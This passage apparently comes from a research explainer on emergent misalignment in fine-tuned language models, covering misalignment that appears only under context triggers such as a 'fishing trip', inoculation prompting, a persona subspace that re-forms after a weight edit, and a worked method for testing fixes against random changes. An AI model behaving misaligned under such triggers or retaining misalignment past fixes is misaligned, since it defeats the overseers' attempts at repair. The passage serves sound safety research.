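For the first two rows, the rewording asked only for the answer as a Python string. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

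Inoculation prompting has the same weakness. It adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour expected, such as telling the model that it is malicious, so that the model is less likely to behave badly without the instruction. After training, misalignment returned under the original instruction and sometimes under harmless ones, including a request to be truthful. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to an earlier stage of training, which reduced misalignment outside the training domain from 0.41 to 0.17, about as low as inoculation prompting achieved.

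These results suggest that a repair can change when a component becomes active but leave it able to cause harm. Nadaf found more direct evidence after editing the weights to erase the persona subspace. The same small push as before brought the misalignment back, and about 97% of the subspace had re-formed in the space the edit was supposed to have cleared.

### Checking a fix for side effects

Researchers can test whether the effects of a weight change spread through a shared component by measuring performance on tasks known to depend on the altered part and on tasks of similar difficulty and format that don't. They also need to repeat both measurements with a random change of equal size in the same layers instead, much as Li and Subramani compared each ablation with a random one.

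Suppose that the results are as follows:

| Change to the model | Tasks that use the altered part | Matched tasks that don't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| The fix | 70% | 85% |
| Random change of equal size | 84% | 85% |

The fix costs 20 points on the first set of tasks, but some of that would have happened anyway. The part attributable to sharing is

(84 − 70) − (85 − 85) = 14 points

If the random change had done as much damage as the fix, the size of the change would be the likely cause. If the fix had harmed both sets of tasks equally and the random change had harmed neither, the fix would have altered something that all the tasks depend on.

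The 14 points have a standard error of about 5.5 with 200 questions in each set, and about 2.4 with 1,000. Several random changes are better than one, because a single one may be unusually harmless by chance.

A random change to the weights may do less damage than a fix of the same size, because it mostly affects directions that the model rarely uses. A stricter comparison uses a second random change, scaled until it harms the prediction of ordinary text as much as the fix does. For the edit to OLMo-2, that would mean deleting random components until perplexity reached 22.84 and then testing arithmetic.

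For fine-tuning, a random change can't separate the effects of the data's content from the effects of training itself. That requires a second copy of the model trained on the same prompts with good answers, which Domingues and colleagues used. It may be unclear in advance which tasks share the altered part. Comparing features before and after training can suggest where to look, sometimes before any behaviour changes. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%.

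Both sets of tasks should include prompts that resemble the data used for the fix. For example, a model trained on insecure code should be asked some ordinary questions in the form of code.
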